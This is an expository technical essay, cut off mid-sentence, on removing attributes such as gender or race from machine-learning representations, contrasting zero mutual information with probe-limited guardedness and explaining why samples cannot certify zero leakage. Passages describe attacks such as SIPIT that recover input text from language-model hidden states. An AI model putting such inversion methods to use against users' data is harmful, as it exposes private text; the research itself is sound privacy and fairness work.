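# What it means to remove an attribute from a representation: zero mutual information and observer-limited definitions

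## Removing an attribute, and from whom

Attribute removal, or concept erasure, changes the numbers that a machine-learning model computes from an input so that they no longer reveal a chosen property, such as a person's gender, age or race. These numbers form a vector called the representation (X), which engineers use in place of the original text, image or record to train later models. The property to be removed is called the attribute (Z). The usual motive is fairness, since a model that screens job applicants should not use gender. Another is privacy, since a phone may send the representation to a remote server whose operator should not learn the owner's age. Whether the removal has worked depends on who will examine the representation afterwards.

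### What a representation carries

RAD-DINO, a model for chest radiographs, turns an image into a vector of 768 numbers. A hospital that wants to detect an enlarged heart, for example, can train a small classifier on those numbers without changing the large model. But the numbers also contain demographic information. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained linear classifiers on the vectors of 15,000 patients. The classifiers predicted sex with an AUC of 0.998, age group with 0.872 and self-reported race with 0.802. (For a yes-or-no attribute, the AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.) Clinicians cannot tell race from such an image, and RAD-DINO learned from images alone, without labels for any of these attributes.

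Some of the information about an attribute in a representation is already present in the input text. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines a 2024 result on the chat model Llama-2-Chat-13B, in which linear classifiers on the model's internal vectors predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. Weighted counts of the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, used without a language model, do about as well (0.98 for age, 0.92 for gender). A vector that summarises a text well will tend to contain the information about attributes that the wording reveals.

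Training a network on a narrow task only partly filters out unrelated attributes. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a network to tell men from women in photographs of faces, then tried to predict race from its last layer before the output. They were right 62% of the time, against 43% for always guessing the most common race, although gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the data. Accuracy stayed between 60% and 62% when they restricted the training photographs to faces of a single race. They conjecture that a network trained on complex data learns general features even when its task is simple. These features also make a representation worth reusing, so a useful representation tends to contain the unwanted attribute as well.

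### Erasers and probes

An eraser is a function h that takes the representation X and returns a changed one, X' = h(X), meant to be useless for predicting Z. A very simple eraser for sex finds the mean vector of the women and the mean vector of the men, then deletes from every vector its component along the line between them. The two groups then have the same mean. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) uses this method to erase age and sex from the vectors of retinal photographs and chest radiographs. It also uses the eraser of this linear kind that moves the vectors least, which was derived in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). Other erasers are neural networks. An eraser that mapped every input to zero would remove any attribute along with everything else, so h must also keep what some legitimate task (Y) needs.

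People usually test an eraser by training a probe, a classifier that predicts Z from the erased vector X'. They fit it on some erased vectors with known Z and score it on others. If it scores no better than chance, they count the attribute as removed. For linear probes, Sharma calls this result "the usual criterion for success".

An attribute can still be predictable from a representation after the adversary used in training falls to chance. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network on tweets against an adversary, a classifier that learns during the training to predict the tweet author's race. The adversary ended at chance (49.0%), but a fresh classifier of the same design reached 56.0% on the same data. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) showed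 that the corresponding results for gender and age mostly disappeared on new samples of text, but they did not retest race, where the fresh classifier had scored 59.7% on unseen tweets.

The gap can be much wider when the second classifier is of a more flexible kind. In Sharma's experiments the linear probes came out at or slightly below chance after erasure, with AUCs from 0.44 to 0.49. A small neural network with one hidden layer could still tell patients of sixty and over from younger ones. On one set of retinal photographs it reached 0.721 after the erasure and 0.722 before it, which is to say that for this network nothing had happened. On a smaller set the erasure did have some effect, and the score fell from 0.896 to 0.774. Askari and Golnari report the same pattern for sex in the RAD-DINO vectors: the linear probe drops from 0.998 to 0.683 and the small network from 0.998 to 0.994.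 (The linear probe should have dropped further. They suspect that it did not because they fitted the eraser to single images and then probed averages over each patient's images.)

Whether an attribute can be recovered can depend on the probe even when nothing has been erased. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compares probes on the unmodified vectors of several X-ray models. For some of the models, a small neural network can predict race but a linear probe can't.

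So a probe that scores at chance is ambiguous. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes an auditor who must certify that a language model does not encode gender stereotypes. A poor probe score may mean that the stereotype is absent or that the probe cannot detect it. The score depends partly on the model, but also on how the two groups' vectors are arranged, how many inputs carry any demographic evidence, and the sample size. Distinguishing the two cases precisely requires a measure of how much an observer learns from a representation. An observer is anyone or anything that tries to predict Z from the representation, such as a probe.

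### Log loss, entropy and mutual information

Suppose an observer has to predict a fair coin Z and sees nothing. She does not name a side. She gives each side a probability q, and after the toss she pays a penalty of −log₂ q(z), where z is the side that came up. This penalty is the log loss, in bits. A forecast of one half costs her 1 bit whatever happens. If she puts 0.9 on heads instead, heads costs her only 0.15 bits, but tails costs 3.32, and over many tosses she pays 1.74 on average. For any coin, the forecast with the lowest expected log loss is the true probability. The expected loss at that forecast is the entropy of Z:

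H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because giving heads a higher probability improves the prediction.

Now let her look at X before she makes her forecast. The best forecast is then p(z|x), the probability of z given what she saw, and her expected loss is the conditional entropy:

H(Z|X) = −Σ p(x,z) log₂ p(z|x)

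Mutual information is the difference that looking made:

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

If Z is the outcome of a fair coin toss and X is a sharp photograph of the coin after it has landed, H(Z|X) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. If X is instead a report that is right nine times in ten, whichever side came up, H(Z|X) is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If X is the toss of some other coin, the mutual information is 0. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Z are independent, meaning p(z|x) equals p(z) for every x that can occur.

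All this assumes that the observer can compute p(z|x), however complicated it is. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes explicit that entropy and mutual information describe an observer who can use any prediction function. Every probe is limited to a smaller set of functions. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the coordinates, so it may recover none of the information that x contains about z.

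### Two coordinates and their product

Let the representation have two coordinates, X₁ and X₂. Each is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and they are independent. The attribute Z is the sign of their product. That gives four points, each with probability one quarter:

| X₁ | X₂ | Z |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |

Z is +1 at two points and −1 at the other two, so its entropy H(Z) is 1 bit, the same as that of a fair coin flip.

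A linear observer computes a score s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts it into a probability that Z is +1 using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If b and both weights are zero, the forecast is one half everywhere and the average log loss is 1 bit. No other values of b and the weights do better. At the two points where Z is +1, the scores are b + w₁ + w₂ and b − w₁ − w₂, which average to b. At the two points where Z is −1, the scores are b + w₁ − w₂ and b − w₁ + w₂, which also average to b. Log loss is a convex function of the score (its graph curves upward), so the average loss at two scores is never less than the loss at their average. The observer therefore does at least as well by setting both weights to zero and giving the same forecast at every point. Because Z is equally likely to be +1 or −1, no constant forecast has an average loss below 1 bit. Belrose and colleagues prove more generally that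 when every group has the same mean vector, no linear predictor improves on a constant one under any convex loss. Here both groups have the mean (0, 0).

The conclusion depends on the choice of loss. It fails for accuracy, because the linear rule "guess +1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, otherwise guess −1" is right at three of the four points. Setting b = −0.5 and w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 gives the same guesses, but the forecast puts probability 0.62 on the correct answer at three points and only 0.18 at (−1, −1). Its average log loss is 1.13 bits, worse than the 1 bit from a 50/50 forecast at every point. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) warn in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that protection in terms of log loss does not by itself limit accuracy. AUC gives the same verdict as log loss in this example. Flipping the signs of both coordinates leaves every Z unchanged but reverses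 the ranking of the scores, so the AUC of any linear score must equal one minus itself, which makes it 0.5. An auditor who ran a linear probe and reported the AUC would therefore pass this representation.

An observer who can also do one multiplication computes x₁x₂, which always equals Z. Her log loss is 0, so H(Z|X) is 0 and I(X;Z) is 1 bit, the maximum for an attribute with two values. A neural network with two hidden units can also compute Z, since |x₁ + x₂| − 1 equals Z at all four points. Measured by log loss, Z is absent from x₁ and x₂ for the linear observer, even though the observer who can multiply recovers it exactly from the same two numbers.

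### Two definitions

A claim of removal can mean two things. Under the strict definition, an eraser removes Z when I(X';Z) = 0, so that no observer can predict Z from X' better than by ignoring X'. Under the observer-limited definition, an eraser removes Z when no observer in a stated class V can beat that baseline by more than some tolerance, which may be zero. Ravfogel and colleagues call this second condition guardedness and measure departures from it by V-information, the reduction in log loss that observers in V can achieve by using the representation.

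Researchers disagree about which of these to aim for, or at least which to settle for. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, treat protection against all adversaries as the goal of concept erasure. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, object to defining removal by the failure of a chosen probe or adversary, because what counts as removed then depends on the choice. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, define removal as independence, and criticize earlier nonlinear erasers for leaving unclear whether the attribute is gone or only harder to recover.

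These complaints are fair, but the strict definition is hard to meet. The theorem of Simai and colleagues covers a representation that is already exactly independent of the attribute, and they say that training on a finite sample may not produce one. The linear eraser of Belrose and colleagues provably protects the data used to fit it, but only against linear observers. A buyer of erased data has to choose between a proven guarantee against a weak class of observers and a less certain one against all observers. To choose well, the buyer would need to know how far protection against one class V extends to observers outside it, and which uses of the data require that broader protection.

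## Removal as zero mutual information: what it guarantees and what it costs

Under the strict definition of removal, I(X';Z) = 0, no observer can learn anything about the attribute Z from the erased representation X'. This limits how useful X' can be for a task, and the limit is severe when the task correlates with Z.

### Identical distributions

Suppose Z is gender. Take the erased vectors of all the women and look at how they are distributed, then do the same for the men. Mutual information is the average distance between each group's distribution and the overall one:

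I(X';Z) = Σ p(z) D(p(x'|z) ‖ p(x'))

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A sum of such divergences is zero only if every divergence is zero. So I(X';Z) = 0 exactly when the women's vectors have the same distribution as the men's, which means that X' and Z are independent. If knowing z doesn't change the probability of any x', then by Bayes' rule knowing x' doesn't change the probability of any z. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, states the goal of concept erasure as identical distributions for every value of the attribute.

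Requiring equal distributions is much stricter than requiring equal means. In the earlier example of four equally likely points (±1, ±1), where the attribute Z is the sign of the product X₁X₂, the groups Z = +1 and Z = −1 both have mean (0, 0) but share no points. An easy way to erase Z exactly here is to keep X₁ and delete X₂, because X₁ is equally likely to be +1 or −1 in both groups.

### The data processing inequality

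Whatever an observer does with an erased vector is a computation on X', perhaps with some randomness added. Call its result U. The data processing inequality says that

I(U;Z) ≤ I(X';Z)

The proof takes one step. The chain rule splits the information that X' and U together carry about Z in two ways:

I(X';Z) + I(U;Z|X') = I(U;Z) + I(X';Z|U)

The second term on the left is the information U adds about Z for someone who already has X'. It is zero because U comes from X' alone. The last term on the right cannot be negative, and the inequality follows.

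If I(X';Z) is zero, then I(U;Z) is zero for every U computed from X' alone. U may be a probe's guess, a hiring score, a second representation, or the output of a network that hasn't been designed yet. The result holds regardless of how much computing power or training data is used.

Zero mutual information between X' and Z guarantees only that X' alone carries no information about Z, and gives no protection against an observer with side information. In the four-point example, X₁ and X₂ are each independent of Z, but an observer who gets X₁ from one supplier and X₂ from another can multiply them and recover Z exactly.

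The inequality also holds only on average, as Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) show in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*. In one of their examples, a program reports a yes-or-no answer truthfully with probability 2/3 and otherwise reverses it. A second step leaves every "no" unchanged and turns half of the "yes" outputs into "no". If both answers are equally likely, the second step lowers an observer's average chance of guessing right from 67% to 58%. But if the true answer is "no", the program reports "yes" and the second step turns it back, an observer who sees only the final output guesses right, while one who sees the intermediate output guesses wrong. This complication doesn't arise when the mutual information is exactly zero, because no output changes the observer's probabilities.

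### Small amounts of leakage

An eraser fitted to data seldom reaches exactly zero mutual information, so we need to know how well an observer can guess Z when, say, 0.01 bits remain. Let Z have two equally common values, and let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of X' in the two groups. The best observer guesses the group in which x' is more probable, and is right with probability 1/2 + T/2. Here T is the total variation distance, half the sum of |P₀(x') − P₁(x')| over all x', which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

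To relate T to the mutual information, note that the overall distribution lies midway between P₀ and P₁, at a distance of T/2 from each. Pinsker's inequality says that a divergence in bits is at least 2/ln 2 times the square of the total variation distance. Averaging over the two groups gives

I(X';Z) ≥ (2/ln 2)(T/2)² = T²/(2 ln 2)

So T is at most √(2 I ln 2), and the observer's accuracy is at most

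1/2 + √(I ln 2 / 2)

*On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2022) also uses Pinsker's inequality and the link between total variation and error to relate different measures of leakage.

| Leakage in bits | Upper bound on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68.6% |
| 0.01 | 55.9% |
| 0.001 | 51.9% |
| 0.0001 | 50.6% |

The bound is close to exact when leakage is this small. A yes-or-no signal that agrees with Z 55.9% of the time, for example, carries about 0.01 bits. In a file of a million people, that allows about 59,000 more correct guesses than coin flips would give. Because the bound grows with the square root of the leakage, cutting leakage a hundredfold reduces the advantage over guessing only tenfold.

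How the leakage is spread matters too. An eraser that reveals the gender of one person in a hundred and nothing about anyone else also leaks 0.01 bits. The observer's overall accuracy is then only 50.5%, but the observer is certain about that 1%. Mutual information weights each output by its probability, so it can be small even when a rare output reveals a great deal. For this reason, Zamani and colleagues also study stricter criteria, which limit how far any single output may shift the distribution of the attribute.

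### What a correlated task loses

Suppose a label Y takes the value A for 90% of women and 10% of men, in a population with equal numbers of each, and the original representation predicts Y perfectly. After exact erasure, X' is independent of gender, so any prediction computed from X' is A for the same share q of women and men. The prediction is wrong for at least |0.9 − q| of the women and |q − 0.1| of the men. These shares add up to at least 0.8 for any q, so the average error is at least 40%. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to at most 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing, whatever eraser or size of network is used.

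The general statement in bits is

I(X';Y) ≤ H(Y|Z) = H(Y) − I(Y;Z)

This holds because X' carries at least as much information about Y and Z together as about Y alone. The information about the pair is I(X';Z) + I(X';Y|Z), where the first term is zero and the second is at most H(Y|Z). If the original representation fully determined the label, removal therefore loses at least as much information about the label as the label shares with the attribute. The bound requires no loss when the label is independent of the attribute.

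In the example, H(Y|Z) is 0.47 bits out of 1. For this symmetric case, Zamani and colleagues calculate that the true maximum is lower. It equals twice the share of people who depart from their group's pattern, which is 0.2 bits here. Publishing only some of the labels achieves this maximum. Among every hundred women, the published labels are those of the ten who have B and ten of those who have A. Among every hundred men, they are those of the ten who have A and ten of those who have B. Everyone else is marked "unknown". Women and men then have the same distribution of outputs.

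That scheme needs both the label and the gender as input. An eraser with access to less may have to destroy all the information. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) proves this for the smallest case, in which the eraser has access only to a binary variable correlated with a binary attribute. The eraser's output can then be exactly independent of the attribute only if it carries no information about the variable. If the eraser has access to both, some information can survive whenever the attribute doesn't completely determine the label, a result that *Extended Functional Representation Lemma* (2024) restates. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) calls a case "nontrivial" only when a release can be independent of the private data and still depend on the useful data. Whether a case is nontrivial depends on the joint distribution of the data, so one can ask this before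 building an eraser.

Losing accuracy isn't always harmful. If the label records past discrimination in hiring, the part of it that correlates with gender may be the part an employer should not predict.

### The most that a perfect eraser can keep

A company that sells representations may not know what its customers will use them for. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, therefore measure usefulness by I(X';X), the information that the erased representation keeps about the original. They call erasure perfect when I(X';Z) = 0, and they consider erasers that see X but not Z. The chain rule gives

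I(X';X) = I(X';Z) + I(X';X|Z) − I(X';Z|X)

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The last is zero because the eraser computes X' from X alone. What remains is I(X';X|Z), which cannot exceed H(X|Z), the uncertainty about the representation that is left for someone who knows the attribute. So

I(X';X) ≤ H(X|Z)

They assume that X, X' and Z take finitely many values, that X has more possible values than Z, and that no value of X occurs in two groups. The last assumption means that X determines Z, so H(X|Z) equals H(X) − H(Z). The least information that perfect erasure can lose is then H(Z), the entropy of the attribute. For a balanced binary attribute, this is one bit, however large the representation is.

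In the four-point example, H(X) is 2 bits and H(Z) is 1 bit, so a perfect eraser can keep at most 1 bit. Keeping either X₁ or X₂ reaches that maximum. But if a customer wants to predict X₁, an eraser that keeps X₁ preserves everything she needs, while one that keeps X₂ preserves nothing she can use. Neither eraser helps her predict the product, because the product is Z.

Keeping X₁ is a simple case of what Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call a perfect erasure function, which pairs each point of one group with an equally probable point of the other and maps both to the same output. This works whenever the groups have the same list of probabilities, in any order. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say the bound cannot be reached when the groups' probabilities differ, and in that case they use a randomised eraser that maps every group onto one common distribution.

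The theorem of Zamani and colleagues implies otherwise: when X determines Z, a randomised eraser can always reach H(X|Z). A small case shows how. Let one group have the values a and b with probability 1/2 each, and let the other, equally common, have c with probability 3/4 and d with probability 1/4. The eraser has three outputs:

| Input | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | always | never | never |
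| b | never | half the time | half the time |
| c | 2/3 of the time | 1/3 of the time | never |
| d | never | never | always |

In both groups the three outputs have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the output is independent of the group. Someone who knows the group can still recover the input from the output, so the eraser keeps the full H(X|Z), which is 0.91 bits here. Mapping the second group onto the two values of the first keeps only 0.66 bits.

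Users who can tolerate some leakage may want to keep more. The erasure funnel, ε(u), is the smallest leakage I(X';Z) that any eraser can achieve while keeping at least u bits about X. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues take two bounds on it from earlier work on privacy:

max(0, u − H(X|Z)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(X;Z)/H(X)

The upper bound comes from a simple eraser that passes X on unchanged with probability u/H(X) and otherwise outputs a blank. It keeps u bits on average and leaks a fraction u/H(X) of I(X;Z), so the best eraser never has to leak more than that. The lower bound follows from the chain rule, which implies that any eraser keeping u bits leaks at least u − H(X|Z). In the four-point example, the best eraser that keeps 1.5 bits therefore leaks between 0.5 and 0.75 bits. Releasing X₁ always and X₂ half the time achieves the lower bound of 0.5 bits.

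### Real embeddings

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues applied their method to online comments that an OpenAI embedding model had turned into vectors of 3,072 numbers, which they call GPT-4 representations. The attribute to remove was the religion a comment concerned, in six categories, and the later task was to score the comment's toxicity. Their eraser leaked much less information about religion than the earlier erasers they compared it with, and kept about as much of the original vectors as the earlier nonlinear ones. It also made the toxicity scores depend less on religion, with little loss of accuracy.

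However, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to this experiment. The experiment had to estimate each group's distribution from a sample, and it measured leakage with a small neural network, which can only give a lower bound on the mutual information (a quantity that is hard to estimate from samples in any case). The finite-support assumption also suits such data poorly, because almost every vector in a collection of long vectors occurs only once. If all the vectors in a group are equally probable, then any one-to-one pairing between groups of equal size is optimal by the measure I(X';X), even a random one. A random pairing would send neighbouring vectors to unrelated places, and a later classifier could learn little from the result.

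Saillenfest extends the theory to continuous distributions, where each group gets its own smooth, invertible map onto a shared distribution, and points out that infinitely many such maps exist. His method narrows the choice by favouring maps under which moving a vector from one group to another is roughly a fixed shift. It rotates all the vectors, reshapes the distribution of each coordinate into a bell curve separately for each group, and repeats. This requires each vector's group, which a classifier has to predict. Where groups overlap, the classifier makes mistakes, and the misassigned vectors keep the distributions from matching exactly.

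Removing gender with Saillenfest's eraser made occupation harder to predict. On short biographies that the language model BERT had turned into vectors, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's occupation fell from 80.0% to 70.2%. With two earlier nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, it fell to 55.4% and 51.2%. After Saillenfest's eraser, probes for gender did no better than always guessing the more common gender.

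But the occupation classifier's predictions still differed between women and men. The demographic parity gap, a measure of that difference, fell only from 0.572 to 0.391 with his eraser, and to 0.314 and 0.285 with the other two. The predictions are computed from X', so by the data processing inequality the gap would be zero, apart from sampling noise, if X' were independent of gender. So none of the three erasers achieved independence, and removal was only partial despite the loss of ten percentage points.

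### Hidden states that determine the text

A language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in theory, these hidden states lose none of the text, even though a long prompt ends up in a vector of fixed size. The theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chat models, in which the hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. With probability one, any two different prompts give different final hidden states at the last token.

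The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and components that are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the common activation function GELU satisfies. The starting weights must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof fixes two prompts and considers the squared distance between their hidden states, which is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve has no area. Some weights separate the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere, and random initial weights give the prompts different hidden states with probability one. A training step cannot map a region of positive volume into a set with no volume, so the hidden states also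 differ with probability one after training. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the result holds for all of them at once.

Someone can deliberately create collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding vector. A more serious limitation is that the theorem treats weights as exact real numbers. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, points out that the proof does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, both of which are common, so the evidence for models in use has to come from tests.

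Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than one millionth apart, and found none in any of the models at any layer. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. For two models, they then took the ten prompts whose states lay closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared the resulting states. They found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

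Rounding hidden states coarsely enough can create collisions. Von Strauss found none among his prompts at full precision or after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits per number, but found a few after rounding to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits and still found none. These findings are compatible because a network with rounded weights still computes finely graded hidden states, while rounding the states themselves can make nearby ones identical.

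If different texts always give different hidden states, then the text is a function of the hidden state as well as the other way round. Apply the data processing inequality in both directions. The hidden state cannot carry more information about an attribute than the text does, because the model computes it from the text. It cannot carry less, because one can compute the text from it. So I(X;Z) equals the mutual information between the text and Z, for every attribute Z, including those that nobody has thought to test. (If the text gives no clue to the writer's age, neither does the hidden state.)

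The same argument shows that an invertible edit removes no information about the attribute. Rotating the vectors, rescaling them or shuffling their coordinates leaves I(X;Z) unchanged. Such an edit can still defeat a particular observer. In an experiment in *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), an attacker who did not know that the hidden states had been put through a fixed random projection scored worse than always guessing the most common token, but the projection also largely prevented useful learning. If such a projection is invertible, an attacker who knows about it can undo it.

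Erasers that delete one direction from the vectors probably do little better by this standard. Deleting a direction gives two texts the same vector only if their hidden states differ along that direction alone, which would be a coincidence among finitely many points in a space of thousands of dimensions. A linear eraser may therefore stop every linear observer from recovering the attribute and still leave the mutual information unchanged or nearly unchanged. To reduce it to zero, an eraser has to give texts from different groups the same vector or add noise, and lose as much information about X and Y as the bounds require.

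### Recovering the text in practice

A function can be invertible in principle but very hard to invert. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers text from hidden states one token at a time. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It then holds that token fixed and repeats the search at each later position in turn. The number of trials is at most the length of the text times the size of the vocabulary, and the algorithm uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. The attacker needs the model's weights and the states at every position of a layer. By the theorem, the last state alone determines the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

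On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the small model GPT-2 in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, whereas trying candidates in random order took over an hour. It also recovered every token of 10-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, trying less than 0.25% of the vocabulary at each position.

Other attacks are less successful, and their success depends on the text. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, the same inversion attack on GPT-2 recovered every token of clinical notes written from a template, but only 65% of the tokens in code and 63% in Wikipedia articles. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a variant that searches the continuous space of embeddings and chooses an actual token only at the end. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts from web pages without error. With twice as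 many search steps and five times as many candidate tokens to check, it recovered 97.5%, but took 27.5 seconds per token.

Most errors were on very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close together. The program recovered names, technical terms and digits almost perfectly, the tokens a user would most want to protect. It could also check its output without the original text, because a wrong token fails to reproduce the observed hidden state. These results cover one small model, short English prompts and an attacker who has the weights.

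Słowikowski and Majewski also ran SIPIT and their own program on the same 100 prompts. The hidden states and the mutual information were the same for both programs. Their program recovered 73 prompts exactly at its standard setting and 96 at a slower one. SIPIT recovered all 100 in less than a twentieth of the time.

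## Why samples cannot show that mutual information is zero

Showing that an eraser has removed Z in the strict sense requires an upper bound on I(X';Z) that is zero or within some small tolerance, but probes give lower bounds. Nobody knows the true joint distribution of real vectors and attributes, so an auditor has to work from a sample. Without further assumptions, no sample, however large, gives a useful upper bound.

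### What a probe establishes

H(Z|X') is the lowest expected log loss that any observer can reach. A probe's expected loss ℓ is at least that high, so

I(X';Z) ≥ H(Z) − ℓ

Suppose Z has two equally common values and a probe has a loss of 0.9 bits on fresh data. Apart from sampling error, the erased vectors then carry at least 0.1 bits about Z, which refutes the claim that Z was removed. If the probe's loss is 1 bit, the inequality gives only I(X';Z) ≥ 0, which holds for any two variables, so the probe's failure doesn't confirm that Z was removed.

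Sorting the vectors into bins and computing the mutual information between bin and attribute has the same limitation. Binning is a computation on X', so by the data processing inequality it can lose information about the attribute but cannot add any. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) therefore uses binning to find only the lower end of a confidence interval when a variable has infinitely many possible values.

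### A trillion random labels

Let X' be a random number between 0 and 1. Divide the interval into 10¹² equal cells and give each a permanent label by tossing a fair coin once. Let Z be the label of the cell that contains X'. Then X' determines Z, and because almost exactly half the cells have each label, I(X';Z) is 1 bit to within about a trillionth.

An auditor who doesn't know the labels draws 10,000 points. These form about 50 million pairs, and each pair shares a cell with probability 10⁻¹², so the chance that at least one pair shares a cell is about 5 in 100,000. If no pair does, every Z in the sample comes from a separate coin toss, and the data look exactly as they would if Z were independent of X'.

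So no procedure can give a useful upper bound for every distribution. Suppose a procedure takes 10,000 points and returns an upper bound that is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution. With the random labels, any bound below 0.99 bits is wrong, so the procedure returns such a bound at most 5% of the time. Data from a perfect eraser differ from these data only when two points share a cell, which happens in 5 of every 100,000 datasets. The procedure therefore returns a bound below 0.99 bits at most 5.005% of the time even for a perfect eraser. The rest of the time, its bound is at least 0.99 bits, which adds almost nothing to the 1-bit bound the auditor already had from the entropy of Z.

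A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because the cells can be smaller. With a million points, 10¹⁶ cells give the same 5 in 100,000. The result depends on how the number of cells compares with n², the square of the sample size. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) finds the same threshold for confidence intervals around the average label at a given input. If the inputs have far more than n² possible values, the intervals cannot become narrower than some constant. If they have far fewer, the width can shrink towards zero. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) proves that for yes-or-no labels and continuous inputs, the intervals stay wide however large the sample. These intervals are for p(z|x'), which strict removal requires to equal p(z) everywhere.

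Tests that only have to decide between dependence and independence face a similar obstacle. *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests* (Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth, 2020) proves that for every test on continuous data that raises a false alarm at most, say, 5% of the time, there is a dependent distribution on which it raises the alarm barely more often than that. The paper also proves that another test can detect the dependence in that distribution with a moderate sample. For instance, someone who has the list of cell labels needs only twenty points, because the list will predict all twenty attributes, which would happen by luck about once in a million times.

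Ruling out an eraser that produces a trillion random labels requires an assumption about the distribution, even though nobody expects a real eraser to do this. Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020) point out in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* that data cannot test such assumptions. As in the example, almost every text probably still has its own language-model vector after a linear erasure, so an auditor rarely sees two people with the same vector and different attributes.

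### Assumptions that give an upper bound

If X' has only a few possible values, the auditor can count how often each occurs with each attribute. Stefani and colleagues derive an interval that is valid at every sample size and for every distribution on a known finite set. They bound the distance between the observed and true frequencies, then bound how much the mutual information can change over that distance. For two yes-or-no variables, 100,000 samples and 95% confidence, their simplest interval extends 0.15 bits to either side of the estimate. So even if an eraser with a yes-or-no output is perfect, the auditor can use this interval to certify only that it leaks at most about 0.15 bits. By the accuracy bound in the previous section, an observer could still be right 73% of the time with that much leakage.

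A refined version of the interval uses the observed frequencies. It is 0.034 bits wide in an example where the true value is 0.53 bits, but 0.105 bits wide in one where the true value is 0.10 bits. The method becomes less precise nearer zero, even though the estimate varies less from sample to sample there.

Assuming finite support helps little when vectors are long. The interval of Stefani and colleagues is useful only if there are more samples than cells, and a vector of 768 numbers has 2⁷⁶⁸ possible values even when each number is rounded to one of two values.

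The auditor could also assume that the density is smooth. In the random-label example, each group's density jumps between 0 and 2 at the edges of cells a trillionth wide, which a known limit on the density's slope would rule out. Pichler and colleagues prove that if the auditor knows such a limit and a bounded region that contains all the data, a histogram estimates the entropy of a continuous distribution with a computable margin of error. Applying this to the whole population and to each group bounds the mutual information. If either the limit or the region is unknown, the entropy cannot be estimated to any guaranteed accuracy.

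The margin grows quickly with the number of coordinates K. If the histogram divides each coordinate into m steps, one term of the margin is ln(1 + (mᴷ − 1)/n), where n is the number of samples. With ten coordinates, ten steps each and a million samples, this term alone is 13 bits, while the attribute's entropy may be 1 bit. Pichler and colleagues call their theorem a "proof-of-concept rather than a practical tool".

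An eraser can also make its output smooth by adding random noise of a known form, so that the auditor doesn't have to guess how smooth it is. In the random-label example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 spreads each point over about a billion cells, and almost nothing about the label survives. Noise can even give a bound without any sample. Suppose the eraser scales every vector to a length of at most r and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. The standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel then implies

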